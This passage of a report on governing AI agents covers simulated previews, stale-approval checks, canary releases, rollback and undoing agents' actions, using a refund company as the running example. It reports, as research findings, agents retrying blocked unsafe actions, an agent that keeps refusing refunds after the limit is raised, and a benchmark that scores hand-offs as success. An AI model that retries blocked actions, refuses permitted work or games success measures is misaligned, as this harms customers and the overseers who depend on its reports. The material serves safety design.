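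Seshadri and colleagues found that tests with simulated customers can underestimate or overestimate an agent's success with real people. They chose 18 retail tasks of varying difficulty and had people from four countries play the customers. On tasks where the agent had always failed in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with them. The average gap between simulated and human results was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A preview that relies on simulated customers could therefore miss harm that falls mainly on one group. The agent was GPT-4o, an old model, so these gaps may differ for current ones.

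*AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Its researchers read 312 replies by simulated users and judged only 4 to be wrong. But a simulated customer can be unusually helpful overall even when each reply is reasonable. In this benchmark too, the agent's score varied with the model simulating the user, from 39.2 with GPT-4.1 to 44.5 with GPT-5.

The definition of success can also mislead. τ-bench passes a run if the final database is as expected and the agent gave the required information. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, customers rated 70.6% of the failed runs as successful and a third of the passed runs as unsuccessful or only partly successful. The refund company should therefore have people play the customers in a small set of easy and hard tasks, and check that the results lead to the same conclusion about the policy.

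### A test against production at Nubank

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated and live results for four versions of an agent that handles card deliveries at the Brazilian bank Nubank. Each version was tested in 250 conversations where both the customer and the tools were simulated, and in 1,000 real conversations. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two. A simpler simulator, which prompted a model directly to play the customer, ranked the best version last.

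The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74, but with only four versions, that could easily be due to chance. The absolute scores were less accurate. The worst version had a failure score of 0.556 in simulation and 0.437 in production. Simulated customers also wrote far more. Only 22.4% of them used 50 words or fewer in a whole conversation, compared with 89.0% of real ones.

The bank also used simulation to choose a new model for a later agent. In the simulated runs, the candidate model often failed to retrieve information it needed, so engineers improved its instructions before the live test. In that test, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person rose by 8.82 percentage points. Simulation can therefore find problems worth fixing, though this result doesn't show that the simulator would have predicted the size of the gain.

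Alcobaça and colleagues replaced every tool that changes records with a simulated one, so they didn't test the real systems behind the tools, their delays or their side effects. A refund preview built this way could estimate hand-overs and splitting, but it couldn't reveal that the payment system sometimes pays twice after a timeout.

### How many runs are enough?

Agents given the same task behave differently each time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured this on 500 coding tasks, and Jarmak reports that success rates varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between single runs. Setting the model to choose its most likely output each time didn't remove the variation. According to the paper, detecting a real 2-point difference takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark for each agent, and a 1-point difference takes 36. A 10-point difference may show up in a single run.

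For the refund company, suppose one run of each of the 80 blocked requests produces 20 splits. Because runs vary, the expected number of splits for those requests could be from about 12 to 28. With five runs of each request and the same average, the range narrows to about 17 to 23. These ranges apply only to that week's requests, and more runs can't correct errors in the simulated customers.

Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. Constructed cases can provoke such rare failures, but the company should keep those cases separate from the sample it uses to estimate ordinary rates.

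### Previewing one action before it runs

A company can also preview a single action while the agent works. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that does this for coding agents. The system saves the state of the agent's container, runs the proposed command inside it with outgoing network access off, and records which files the command changed and which connections it attempted. An approver reads a report of these effects. If the approver agrees, the system keeps the result, so the command runs only once. Otherwise, it restores the saved state and tells the agent why.

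This works because the effects stay inside the container. A payment takes effect outside it, so a preview of a refund can only predict the result. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) proposes a simple basis for such predictions. Developers label each tool with one of four kinds of effect, and the "destructive" label covers deleting data, contacting people and moving money. The agent must propose any destructive action and wait for confirmation. A company can also use the labels to count the irreversible actions across all the runs in a policy preview.

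Forecasts don't always help. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) compares agents that have no forecast, agents that may request one, and agents whose actions a guard checks against one. An agent that is merely allowed to request a forecast can skip it or ignore its warning.

Previews also take time. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, recommends previewing any action that is irreversible or visible to others. It warns that previewing every step may be impossible when later steps depend on earlier results.

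### When a preview goes stale

A reviewer may approve a $350 refund after seeing that the order hasn't been refunded. If another agent pays the same customer before the approved refund runs, the preview is out of date. But if the only change is a new note on the order, blocking the refund would be a mistake.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how well different checks tell these situations apart. They used 16 operations on a PostgreSQL database, such as deleting a file or granting a role. A script changed something after the action was chosen but before the action took effect. Some changes, such as withdrawing an approval, made the action unsafe, while others, such as updating an audit counter, were harmless.

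| Check | Unsafe writes, of 3,520 attempts | Blocked after a harmless change, of 1,600 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| Check first, then write in a separate step | 45.5% | 0% |
| Block if anything has changed anywhere | 0% | 100% |
| Block if the record's version number has changed | 0% | 80% |
| Block if the conditions that make the action safe no longer hold | 0% | 0% |

The separate check did not help because the script always made its change between the check and the write. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2% of writes after a separate check were unsafe. The gap between check and write is therefore a small risk in ordinary use, but it is much longer when a preview waits an hour for a reviewer.

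Checking the conditions themselves worked best, but it protects only against problems that somebody thought to include. Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards that the conditions didn't cover, such as an expired approval or an exhausted quota, and this method missed all five every time. The version check caught three of them because they changed the record itself.

One hazard involved state shared by several programs. A file was safe to delete only if nothing referred to it, but another program could add a reference at the same moment. Adding this condition to the deletion didn't help when the two operations overlapped. All 100 deletions went ahead and were unsafe. When both programs had to take the same lock, so that one waited for the other, no unsafe deletions occurred. The lock increased the typical deletion time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. The refund company would need a similar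 lock to enforce a limit on total refunds per order. Without one, two agents could each see that nothing had been paid and each send $150, exceeding a $200 limit.

The source of the version number also matters. When the check used the number the agent wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because agents sometimes wrote a wrong number that happened to match the changed record. When the surrounding software kept the number from the agent's last reading, no writes were unsafe. The models were small, and those that copied the number correctly caused few or none of these errors.

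Finally, the researchers measured how often agents retried an unsafe action after it was blocked. The agents did so in 48.2% of cases when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy of the record. Showing them the current record reduced this to 26.6%. Also telling them that a condition had failed reduced it to 5.2%, and naming the condition reduced it to 1.6%. For the refund, the payment tool should check at the moment of payment that the order is still unpaid, the bank details are the same and the approval still stands. If it refuses the payment, it should name the condition that failed.

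### Cost, delay and copied data

Nubank's simulator produced 100 conversations in under ten minutes. At that speed, the refund company could run its 80 blocked requests five times under each policy in less than 80 minutes. Doing the same for all 1,000 weekly requests would take up to 17 hours. The company could run the blocked requests first, then a sample of the others to look for knock-on effects.

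Building the copy takes more work than running it. At Nubank, most of the engineering work went into connecting the simulator to the agent and keeping the simulated tools consistent with the real ones. Restarting tasks from the middle also adds processor time. When Li and colleagues added up to four restarts to each training run, total processor time rose 71%, from 188 to 321 hours.

For a small, easily reversed change, a solver check and a replay may be enough. A full preview makes more sense when a mistake would move money or affect many customers, unless the rule is urgently needed to stop a current loss. Even careful tests miss some problems. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) cites a survey by the news site VentureBeat in which 42% of respondents who test AI before release said failures had got past their tests. About half of those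 failures reached customers.

A realistic copy also contains real people's data. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who allowed it, removed identifying details automatically, and left out business customers and conversations with attached files. Such exclusions make the sample less representative. If the refund company left out every task with an attachment, it would lose most of the tasks that the e-mail rule affects. Public data avoids the privacy problem but produces less accurate forecasts. Forecasts from an open collection of chats were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those from OpenAI's own recent data.

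Kota recommends placing a unique made-up value in a private test document and checking that it never appears in an answer, a link or an outgoing message. To test the e-mail rule, the company could put a unique made-up number in each of its invented passports, then confirm that agents can still e-mail customers but never send the number. Kota also recommends recording which versions of the model, instructions and policy each test used, and which changes should trigger a new test.

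## Releasing a policy in stages and withdrawing it

Even after a careful preview, the first real test of a new policy comes when the engine starts enforcing it. A canary release limits that test to one part of the fleet, the canary. The rest stays on the old version as a control group, and the company compares the two before going further. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for ordinary software, gives an example in which a fault that breaks 20% of requests breaks only 1% of all traffic because the canary receives 5% of it. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of its own incidents, also in ordinary software.

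### The release sequence

In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) divides a release into four states: candidate, audit-passed, canary and committed. The company freezes the candidate before testing it. An agent that can rewrite its own instructions must not do so during the canary, because the version under observation would no longer be the one that passed the tests. Someone also needs the authority to stop the canary and a written condition for doing so. Lonkar tested the framework's statistics in a simulation, not on a working agent.

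*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence at Uber for the guardrail on its customer-facing agents. The guardrail is a classifier that checks each user request and agent reply against lists of allowed and blocked purposes. Applying a list copies it into a fixed snapshot, so later edits can't alter the version in force. Each new snapshot must pass tests on clear-cut cases, attacks and samples of live traffic. These tests exclude the examples that prompted the edit. A person then approves the snapshot, and the same snapshot goes through shadow mode and limited enforcement before it becomes active. If it performs worse than the previous snapshot, Uber keeps or restores the previous one.

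For the refund company's $200 limit, the sequence might look like this, with invented thresholds.

| Stage | What the company does | When it goes on |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Freezes the rule, the tool definitions and the agent's instructions under one number | Someone other than the author has approved that exact version |
| Tests | Runs the solver, the replay and the paired runs | The solver finds no newly permitted request, and agents rarely split refunds |
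| Shadow mode | Logs the new decisions for two weeks | The log shows 60 to 100 flips a week, all to deny |
| Canary | Enforces the limit for 5% of customers | No order receives more than $200 without review |
| Wider release | Moves to 25%, 50% and 100% | Reviewers clear each day's cases by the next day |
| Baseline | Keeps the version at 100% for a month | The team designates it as known to be good |

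Checking that the number of flips falls between 60 and 100 shows only whether live traffic matches the replay's forecast of 80. As Pal and colleagues stress, a disagreement between two policies isn't in itself an error, so people still have to judge a sample of the flips.

The reviewers' backlog belongs in the table because a policy that sends people too many low-risk cases leads teams to bypass it or approve cases mechanically (*VeriWeave Govern*, 2026). The paper also describes widening enforcement by type of action instead of share of traffic, starting with types the company understands well. The refund company could enforce a new rule on ordinary card refunds first and on refunds to new bank accounts later.

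### PayPal's gateway

PayPal's paper *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway through which the company's staff and applications reach language models. The gateway runs on Envoy, an open-source network proxy, and by September 2026 it served more than 12,000 developers and handled millions of requests a day. Its rules determine who may use which model and how much they may spend. A separate system governs tools, so the gateway provides evidence about releasing policies at scale but not about agents' tool calls.

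The gateway always counts spending, and a separate switch turns enforcement on. PayPal introduces new limits in shadow mode, where people can see how close they are to a limit but nothing is blocked. Administrators can also check a draft rule against current usage before enabling it. Because the gateway keeps a running total for each person, model and period, they can see at once who has already exceeded a draft monthly cap. For the same reason, a cap that takes effect mid-month counts spending from before it existed and can block people immediately.

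When an administrator saves a change, the control system builds a numbered bundle of policies. Each copy of the gateway regularly checks for a new bundle and loads it without restarting. If loading fails, that copy keeps the last good revision, but if the first bundle at startup is invalid, the copy does not serve requests. The administrators' interface shows the saved and enforced revisions separately. Suppose the refund company had a similar system and saved a correction to its mistyped $2,000 limit, but the new bundle failed to load. The engine would keep permitting $1,200 refunds, and an administrator who saw only the saved revision would think the problem was solved.

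PayPal can also tie an approval to the exact changes the approver reviewed, so that it detects any later edits. The published results cover speed, load and availability, but not how many bad rules these steps caught.

### What a 5% canary can detect

AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* advises starting a new version at 5–10% of traffic. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests the same share for prompt changes, with 24 to 48 hours of monitoring. Neither source reports measurements that support these numbers. Whether they are enough to reveal a fault depends on how much traffic there is and how rare the fault is.

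The refund company handles 1,000 requests a week, so a 5% canary receives 50. The mistyped limit affects 15 requests in 1,000, or 1.5%. The probability that none of the 50 is affected is

0.985⁵⁰ ≈ 0.47,

so a week-long canary has a 47% chance of missing the fault entirely. For a 95% chance of including at least one affected request, the number of requests *n* must satisfy

1 − 0.985ⁿ ≥ 0.95,

which gives *n* ≥ 199, or four weeks.

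| Share of traffic | Duration | Requests | Chance that none is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Two days | 14 | 81% |
| 10% | Two days | 29 | 65% |
| 5% | One week | 50 | 47% |
| 10% | One week | 100 | 22% |
| 5% | Four weeks | 200 | 5% |

Tightening the limit is easier to notice. The intended $200 limit affects 8% of requests, and a week-long canary has a 98.5% chance of including at least one of them.

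These calculations assume that each request independently has the same chance of being affected. Lonkar warns that tasks from the same user or session often break this assumption. If the 50 requests came from ten customers with five each, and the fault affected every request from 1.5% of customers, the canary would effectively contain ten independent cases instead of 50, and the chance of missing the fault in a week would be 86%.

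The company also has to recognise an affected request. Since the log doesn't show whether a refund was right or wrong, the company should run the old policy in shadow mode on the canary's traffic and have someone check each refund that the old policy would have refused. A fault in the agent's behaviour doesn't appear as a difference between the two policies' decisions, so the company has to compare rates instead. Suppose 2% of refunds normally lead to a complaint and the new policy raises this to 3.5%. With a one-sided test at the 5% level, the company needs about 660 canary requests, or 13 weeks, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, even if it knows the normal rate exactly.

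Another problem is that checking the results every day raises the chance of a false alarm. If the company applies a test with a 5% false-alarm rate ten times as data accumulate, and stops at the first alarm, that chance rises to about 19%. Lonkar recommends either statistical methods designed for repeated checks or fixed operational limits. For example, the company could stop the canary at the first refund above $500, since neither the old limit nor the intended one permits a refund that large.

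A canary still limits the damage from a fault it doesn't detect. Over four weeks, the mistyped limit would let through about 3 wrong refunds at 5% of traffic, instead of 60 across the whole fleet. For rare but expensive faults, limiting exposure may matter more than the chance of detection. Lonkar lists other ways to reduce exposure, such as limiting the tools, the data, the number of calls or the total budget. The refund company could cap the combined total of the canary's payments above $500 at $3,000, whatever its share of traffic.

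### Dividing a fleet of agents

In ordinary software, a company can often send each request to the old or new version at random. An agent makes many related requests, so the company has to decide which ones should go to the same version.

| Assign by | What happens with the $200 limit |
|---|---|
| Request | An agent whose $350 request is refused can try again, and the second request has a 95% chance of falling under the old limit |
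| Task | The limit stays the same within a conversation, but a customer who starts another one may get a different answer |
| Agent | Setup is simple, but an agent under the new limit can pass a case to one under the old limit |
| Customer | The limit stays the same whichever agent handles the case, but the engine must know the customer on every call |

Assigning by customer suits the refund limit best because it also keeps repeated requests about one order under the same rule. The company should then count customers as well as requests when calculating how long the canary must run.

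Agents under different versions can also affect one another. *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes an Anthropic system in which a lead agent divides a question among subagents, and reports that small changes to the lead agent can unpredictably change how the subagents behave. If the refund company changed only a lead agent's policy, the subagents might start making different requests even though nobody had edited their policy. To avoid this, every agent working on a task should receive that task's policy version.

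Google warns that a bad canary can also harm the control group. If canary agents send reviewers many more cases, everyone's cases wait longer, so the two groups may look equally slow even though the new policy caused the delay. Google also strongly advises running only one canary at a time, because the effects of overlapping canaries are hard to tell apart. Comparing last week with this week prevents the groups from affecting each other, but it is risky because a sale or a payment outage could explain the difference.

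### Tasks, approvals and memories that outlive a change

When a new version goes live, some agents are halfway through a task. Anthropic therefore keeps the old and new versions of its research agents running side by side and gradually shifts traffic to the new one, a method it calls rainbow deployment. The same method would let a refund agent finish a case under the limit it started with and keep a promise to the customer. But an agent that works on one case for days would also keep the old permission for days, which is unacceptable if the company is closing a security hole.

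The company therefore has to decide which version of a policy applies when the policy changes during a task. *EnvOS* (2026) includes an insurance task in which the reimbursement limit changes after the agent first reads it. The correct payment is the claim minus the deductible, up to the limit in force at the time of approval. If a customer claims $900 with a $100 deductible and the limit falls from $1,000 to $600 during the task, the agent should approve $600. An agent that relies on its first reading would approve $800. The task's instructions specify that the policy in force at approval applies, and a company's own instructions should be equally clear.

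Saved references can keep an old version running unnoticed. *SkillLifeBench* (2026) tested updates to skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load. In one case, the old version of a skill put a prohibited file into the archives it made. After the update, the records showed the new version as active, but software that reused a saved reference still ran the old one. The agent completed its task either way, so checking only for task success missed the fault. Looking up the current version at each use fixed the problem, as did checking that the saved reference was still valid.

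A cached decision causes the same problem, and blocking the outdated action solves only part of it. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) therefore tests whether a system rejects actions based on an old policy and then carries out the action that the current policy permits. If the refund limit rises from $200 to $500 while an agent is preparing a partial refund of $200, the engine might reject the outdated proposal, but the customer would still be waiting for the full refund.

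An approval can stay pending for much longer than a decision stays cached. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may approve insurance payouts below $5,000. The agent approves $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200, which requires a senior reviewer. The paper's system records the facts and the policy version behind each approval, cancels the permission to act if any of them changes, and checks again immediately before payment.

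They compared this with a system that never rechecks an approval, using 42 scripted cases.

| Outcome | No recheck | Recheck after relevant changes |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated approvals identified, of 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Actions that should not have taken effect but did, of 23 | 15 (65.2%) | 1 (4.3%) |
| Proposed actions sent to a person, of 43 | 5 (11.6%) | 14 (32.6%) |

The researchers wrote the cases themselves, and the comparison system couldn't have caught an outdated approval, so these figures don't predict results in practice. An engine that checked every payment against the current policy would catch many of the same changes. The increase in cases sent to people still matters, because a policy change can make every pending approval outdated at once. If the refund company lowers its limit on a Monday morning, the weekend's approvals could all return to the reviewers. Rechecking only the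 approvals that depend on the changed rule reduces this load. In a separate test with many irrelevant events, treating every change as relevant caused 74 rechecks, while tracking the relevant facts caused none.

Agents' memories are harder to find and correct. An agent in the canary may save a note that refunds above $200 always fail. After the company restores the $500 limit, the agent may still turn customers away, and the engine can't detect this because the agent never makes a request. Lonkar says that withdrawing a version may require restoring a snapshot of the agent's memory, but this also deletes anything useful the agent has learned since the snapshot. If each note records the policy version in force when the agent wrote it, the company can delete only the affected notes. During the canary, the company should also keep the canary group's memories separate from the other group's.

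### Different speeds for tightening and loosening

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a proposed design for governing a company's agents, requires two signatures before a change that loosens a policy takes effect. One person can restrict a policy immediately, and others are notified afterwards, on the grounds that a refusal creates no new security risk. To prevent hasty drafting, an urgent restriction can use only controls already in the approved policy, such as by lowering a ceiling, and it goes through the ordinary process later.

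The following example supports this for urgent cases. Suppose that 10 of the 80 weekly requests between $200 and $500 are fraudulent, with an average value of $350. Over four weeks, a 5% canary of the $200 limit would stop about 2 fraudulent refunds and let the other 38 through, worth $13,300. Enforcing the limit for everyone would stop all 40, but it would also hold up 280 legitimate requests. That may be worthwhile if there are enough people to review the held requests. As in shadow mode, a looser limit has no such cost.

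However, a refusal can do serious harm. In Pal and colleagues' benchmark, adding a list of blocked purposes to the list of allowed ones reduced the share of unacceptable messages let through from 4.7% to 2.0%, but raised the share of legitimate messages blocked from 3.6% to 8.2%. Uber's central list of attack patterns applies to all its agents, so one overly broad entry could block legitimate users everywhere. Pushing a restriction to a whole system at once has also caused large outages. An urgent restriction should therefore go through at least the solver and a replay, which take minutes, and a restriction that isn't urgent should go through a canary like any other change.

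The solver's check for newly permitted requests can also determine which procedure applies, whatever the author calls the change. An edit that both tightens and loosens a policy is best split in two, so that the tightening doesn't have to wait for the loosening. When a model judges requests against rules written in prose, a solver can't determine whether an edit tightens or loosens them, so the company should treat every edit as a possible loosening.

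AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* makes no such distinction. It places all changes to guardrails in its highest risk tier, which requires approval from a technical lead and a business owner. It also warns that people bypass heavy approval processes in emergencies, and suggests passing a high-risk change to a backup approver if the first approver doesn't respond. A separate fast procedure for adding restrictions would remove one reason to bypass the process. The refund company could prepare a switch that sends every refund request to a person, test it in advance and let any on-call manager use it.

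### When the policy engine fails

A company also has to decide what happens when the engine can't return a decision. If the system fails open, actions proceed without a check, and if it fails closed, they stop. PayPal's gateway fails closed for access and data protection, because a rule that lapses during an outage offers no real protection. It fails open for monitoring, so a fault in the measurements doesn't interrupt work. If a spending rule produces an error, the gateway blocks the request when the rule is being enforced, but only logs the error when the rule is in shadow mode.

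Failing closed also stops harmless work. *The AAM/5C Model* addresses this with short-lived permissions that the policy system issues in advance for a limited set of lower-risk actions. If the engine becomes unavailable, a simpler checkpoint can still allow those actions, up to a quota. Payments and irreversible actions have to wait. During an outage, the refund agent could keep looking up orders and answering questions, but it couldn't send money.

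A checkpoint that loses contact with the policy system might also miss a new restriction, so in this design it refuses actions once its list of withdrawn permissions is older than a fixed limit. PayPal's rule of keeping the last good revision avoids an interruption, but it can leave an old, looser policy in force. The refund company could combine the two approaches by keeping the last good revision for, say, ten minutes and then stopping refunds until the engine has loaded the current one.

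### Withdrawing a version

AWS notes that the most recent earlier version isn't always the right baseline, because it might have been in use for only an hour. AWS also recommends automating a procedure that restores the baseline in under five minutes and rehearsing it every quarter, since a procedure that nobody has run for six months may no longer work. It gives no measured recovery times. According to Lonkar, a complete recovery may require the old memory format and traffic settings in addition to the matching tool definitions.

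Some withdrawals can start automatically. *Statement 36*, part of the Australian government's guidance for AI systems, recommends automatic rollback for critical failures that an agency has defined in advance, and a human decision for all other failures. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) gives leaked data and abnormal patterns of tool calls as examples of triggers.

Automatic rollback is riskier after a restriction, because withdrawing a restriction loosens the policy. Suppose the refund company lowers its limit from $500 to $200 to stop fraud and sets an alarm on the number of refusals. The agent refuses more requests, as intended, which triggers the alarm. The rollback then restores the $500 limit, and the fraudulent refunds resume. An alarm on refusals should therefore alert a person, while an alarm on unexpected payments can restore the stricter version automatically.

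The company may not need to withdraw a version completely. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which concerns updates to robots' capabilities, describes two milder alternatives to immediate removal, which are moving the version back to shadow mode and restricting it to lower-risk settings. For example, if a higher refund limit causes trouble with new customers, the company could keep it for customers with long histories while it investigates.

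A company may also need to give an old rule a new version number when restoring it. In *The AAM/5C Model*, each permission to act carries the number of the policy version that produced it, and the checkpoint rejects permissions numbered below a minimum. Suppose version 7 sets the $500 limit and version 8 the mistyped $2,000 one. When the company discovers the error, it raises the minimum to 9 so that unused permissions from version 8 stop working. Permissions from version 7 would also be rejected, and lowering the minimum to 7 would make the faulty version 8 permissions valid again. The company therefore publishes the old $500 rule as version 9.

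In the system that Bhadane and colleagues describe, restoring an earlier value doesn't revive an approval that the faulty change made outdated, so the company has to check each pending approval again. It also needs a list of every refund that version 8 permitted and version 7 would have refused. If the log records which version each decision used, the company can produce the list by replaying version 8's decisions under the $500 limit.

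## Reversing what agents have already done

The refund company can replay version 8's decisions to list the 15 refunds that the mistyped limit let through. Recovering the money is a separate job, and how much the company can get back depends on what kind of action each step was and what has happened since.

### What an agent can take back

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides a running agent's state into two parts. The epistemic state is what the agent knows, meaning its context, its beliefs and the information it has gathered. Software can always rewind it by cutting off the end of the context. The world state is what the agent has changed outside itself, and software can rewind only some of it. If the refund agent loses its last ten steps of context, it no longer knows it paid a customer $1,200, but the customer still has the money.

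The paper sorts actions into four classes by their effect on the world.

| Class | Definition | Example from the refund company |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | The action doesn't change the world | Looking up an order |
| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | Setting a flag on an order |
| Compensable | Nothing undoes it exactly, but another action makes the result acceptable | Sending an e-mail that a later one can correct |
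| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Sending a payment that has settled |

"Idempotent" usually describes any action that has no further effect when repeated. That includes actions that change something, such as setting a flag to "true", so "read-only" would be a clearer name for the paper's first class.

The class of an action can also change over time, which a fixed label on a tool can't show. For example, the company may be able to cancel a refund before the bank settles it. After settlement, the payment counts as irreversible in this scheme unless the customer agrees to repay it, which makes it compensable.

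Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's tools that fall in the first two classes. The ratio can mislead because it ignores how often the agent uses each tool and how much damage each can do. An agent with nine lookup tools and one payment tool scores 0.9, even though all 15 wrong refunds went through the payment tool.

The paper's main claim is that an agent's ability to adapt is limited by how reversible its actions are. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it matters in practice. A better model can't unsend an e-mail, so the company has to change the tools or delay irreversible steps.

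The paper also proposes a rule for how far back to go when a user changes instructions mid-task. The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, undoes the work from there onward, and keeps everything before it. The researchers tested this on simulated tasks such as planning an event, with DeepSeek-V3 as the agent and another model grading the results from 1 to 5.

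| Response to the new instructions | Quality | Actions discarded | Undo calls | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 1.99 | 0 | 0 | 110.0 |
| Follow them without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 | 0 | 137.0 |
| Undo from the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 136.8 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 3.44 | 116.6 |
| Have them from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 0 | 77.1 |

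The two undo methods didn't differ significantly in quality. The selective one discarded far fewer actions but used more tokens, so it avoids unnecessary reversals without making the model cheaper to run. Avoiding those reversals matters more if each one is a charge to a customer. Neither method came close to the quality of an agent that had the right instructions from the start.

### Sagas

A database can treat several changes as one transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none does. This works poorly for long tasks that involve several companies, because a hotel won't freeze its bookings while an agent looks for a flight. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga as an alternative. As Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, explain, a saga breaks a long transaction into smaller ones, each with its own compensating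 operation. Call the steps T₁, T₂ and so on, and their compensations C₁, C₂ and so on. If the first *k* steps succeed and the next one fails, the full sequence is

T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁.

The compensations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't book a car. It should then cancel the hotel, followed by the flight. Cancelling doesn't restore the original situation exactly, since the traveller may owe fees and the hotel may have turned away another guest.

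Unlike a programmer writing a conventional saga, who knows the steps in advance, an agent chooses its steps as it goes. The system therefore has to either make the agent commit to a plan first, or record the agent's actions and undo them in reverse order.

A saga starts compensating when a step fails, but no step failed when the engine permitted the 15 refunds under the faulty policy. The payments went out and the tasks ended normally, so the company has to start the compensation itself, perhaps a week later and across many finished tasks. The experiments below all concern problems that arise during a task, so they show how well the mechanisms work there but not how well they would reverse the effects of a faulty policy.

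### Three systems that undo an agent's work

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) plans the compensations in advance. According to Perera and colleagues, a model first writes a plan and a person validates it. A model then turns the plan into a program in which every operation has a compensation. If something fails, the program runs the compensations in reverse order. Chang and Geng report that models working without such a system often violated interdependent constraints or failed to recover from disruptions.

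Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a system for repairing faults in cloud services. One agent carries out repairs, and a separate undo agent reverses those that make things worse. The system measures the severity of a fault as

μ = w₁ · alerts + w₂ · broken service agreements + w₃ · lost capacity,

where the weights *w* are positive. Before a repair, it records the current state. After at most 20 commands, it keeps the result if μ is no higher than before. Otherwise, the undo agent works back through a stack of recorded actions, last one first. In one example, an agent installs a faulty software image and the severity rises from 15 to 30. The system restores the earlier state, and the severity returns to 15.

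The guarantee that a repair never leaves the service worse off holds only if one agent at a time changes the system and each undo restores the earlier state exactly. To meet the second condition, STRATUS blocks any action that can't be undone or replaces it with a recoverable one. For example, when an agent asks to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup volume instead. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult for application data and for interactions with outside systems.

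STRATUS solved at least 1.5 times as many repair problems as earlier agents on two benchmarks, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3. These are old models, and the results come from test environments. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a mapping study, lists production results for four other agent systems but only benchmark results for STRATUS. STRATUS's rule would also not have helped the refund company. A wrong $1,200 refund raises no alert and breaks no service agreement, so the severity measure μ stays the same and the system keeps the result. To catch the error, the company would have to include something like "money paid above $500" in μ.

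Robust Agent Compensation (RAC) intercepts each tool call and records it in a log, without needing a plan. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the error looks temporary, then looks for an alternative tool. If neither works, it uses the log to compensate all the completed actions in reverse order and adds a summary of what it did to the agent's context.

Perera and colleagues tested RAC on three tasks with failures that the agent's instructions didn't mention. They compared it with an ordinary agent, the same agent with written advice on recovery, and SagaLLM. The table shows how many of three runs succeeded, first with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with the stronger GPT-5.4.

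| Task | Ordinary agent | With written advice | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines fail temporarily | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Machines fail permanently | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Third of three flight bookings fails, so the agent must cancel the first two | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

The last task is the most relevant to refunds because the agent must undo several steps that have already succeeded. It was also the hardest, and the stronger model failed it in every run with every method. The researchers attribute the poorer results with GPT-5.4 to hallucinations. Three runs per cell are too few to rank the methods, but the results give no reason to trust any method to reverse payments unsupervised.

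The comparison with SagaLLM is also uncertain, because the published code didn't run until Perera's team repaired it. In the repaired version, unexpected failures often made the system write a new plan and undo work that was fine. One planning task involved 137 compensations. When the researchers removed the limits on tokens and rounds of planning from the permanent-failure task, SagaLLM made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before stopping. In a simulation this only uses tokens, but in a company each compensation could cancel a booking or send a message to a customer.

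An agent can also score high on "success" while completing few tasks. On the telecoms tasks of τ²-bench, SagaLLM succeeded in 100% of runs but completed the task in only 2%, because the benchmark also counts a run as a success if the agent hands the customer to a person without leaving side effects. RAC's rate was 99% on both measures.

### Planned and improvised compensations

RAC first looks for compensations that developers have specified, either in the agent's settings or in the tool's description. If it finds none, it uses a model to choose one. In a comparison on seven tasks, both approaches succeeded in every run, but the model's choice was easy because the agents had matching tools, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight".

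A $1,200 refund has no such counterpart. A model that has to improvise might charge the customer's card, which the company may have no right to do without the customer's consent. Because the choice involves law and customer relations, the company can decide before any agent needs to act whether to charge the card, ask for repayment or accept the loss.

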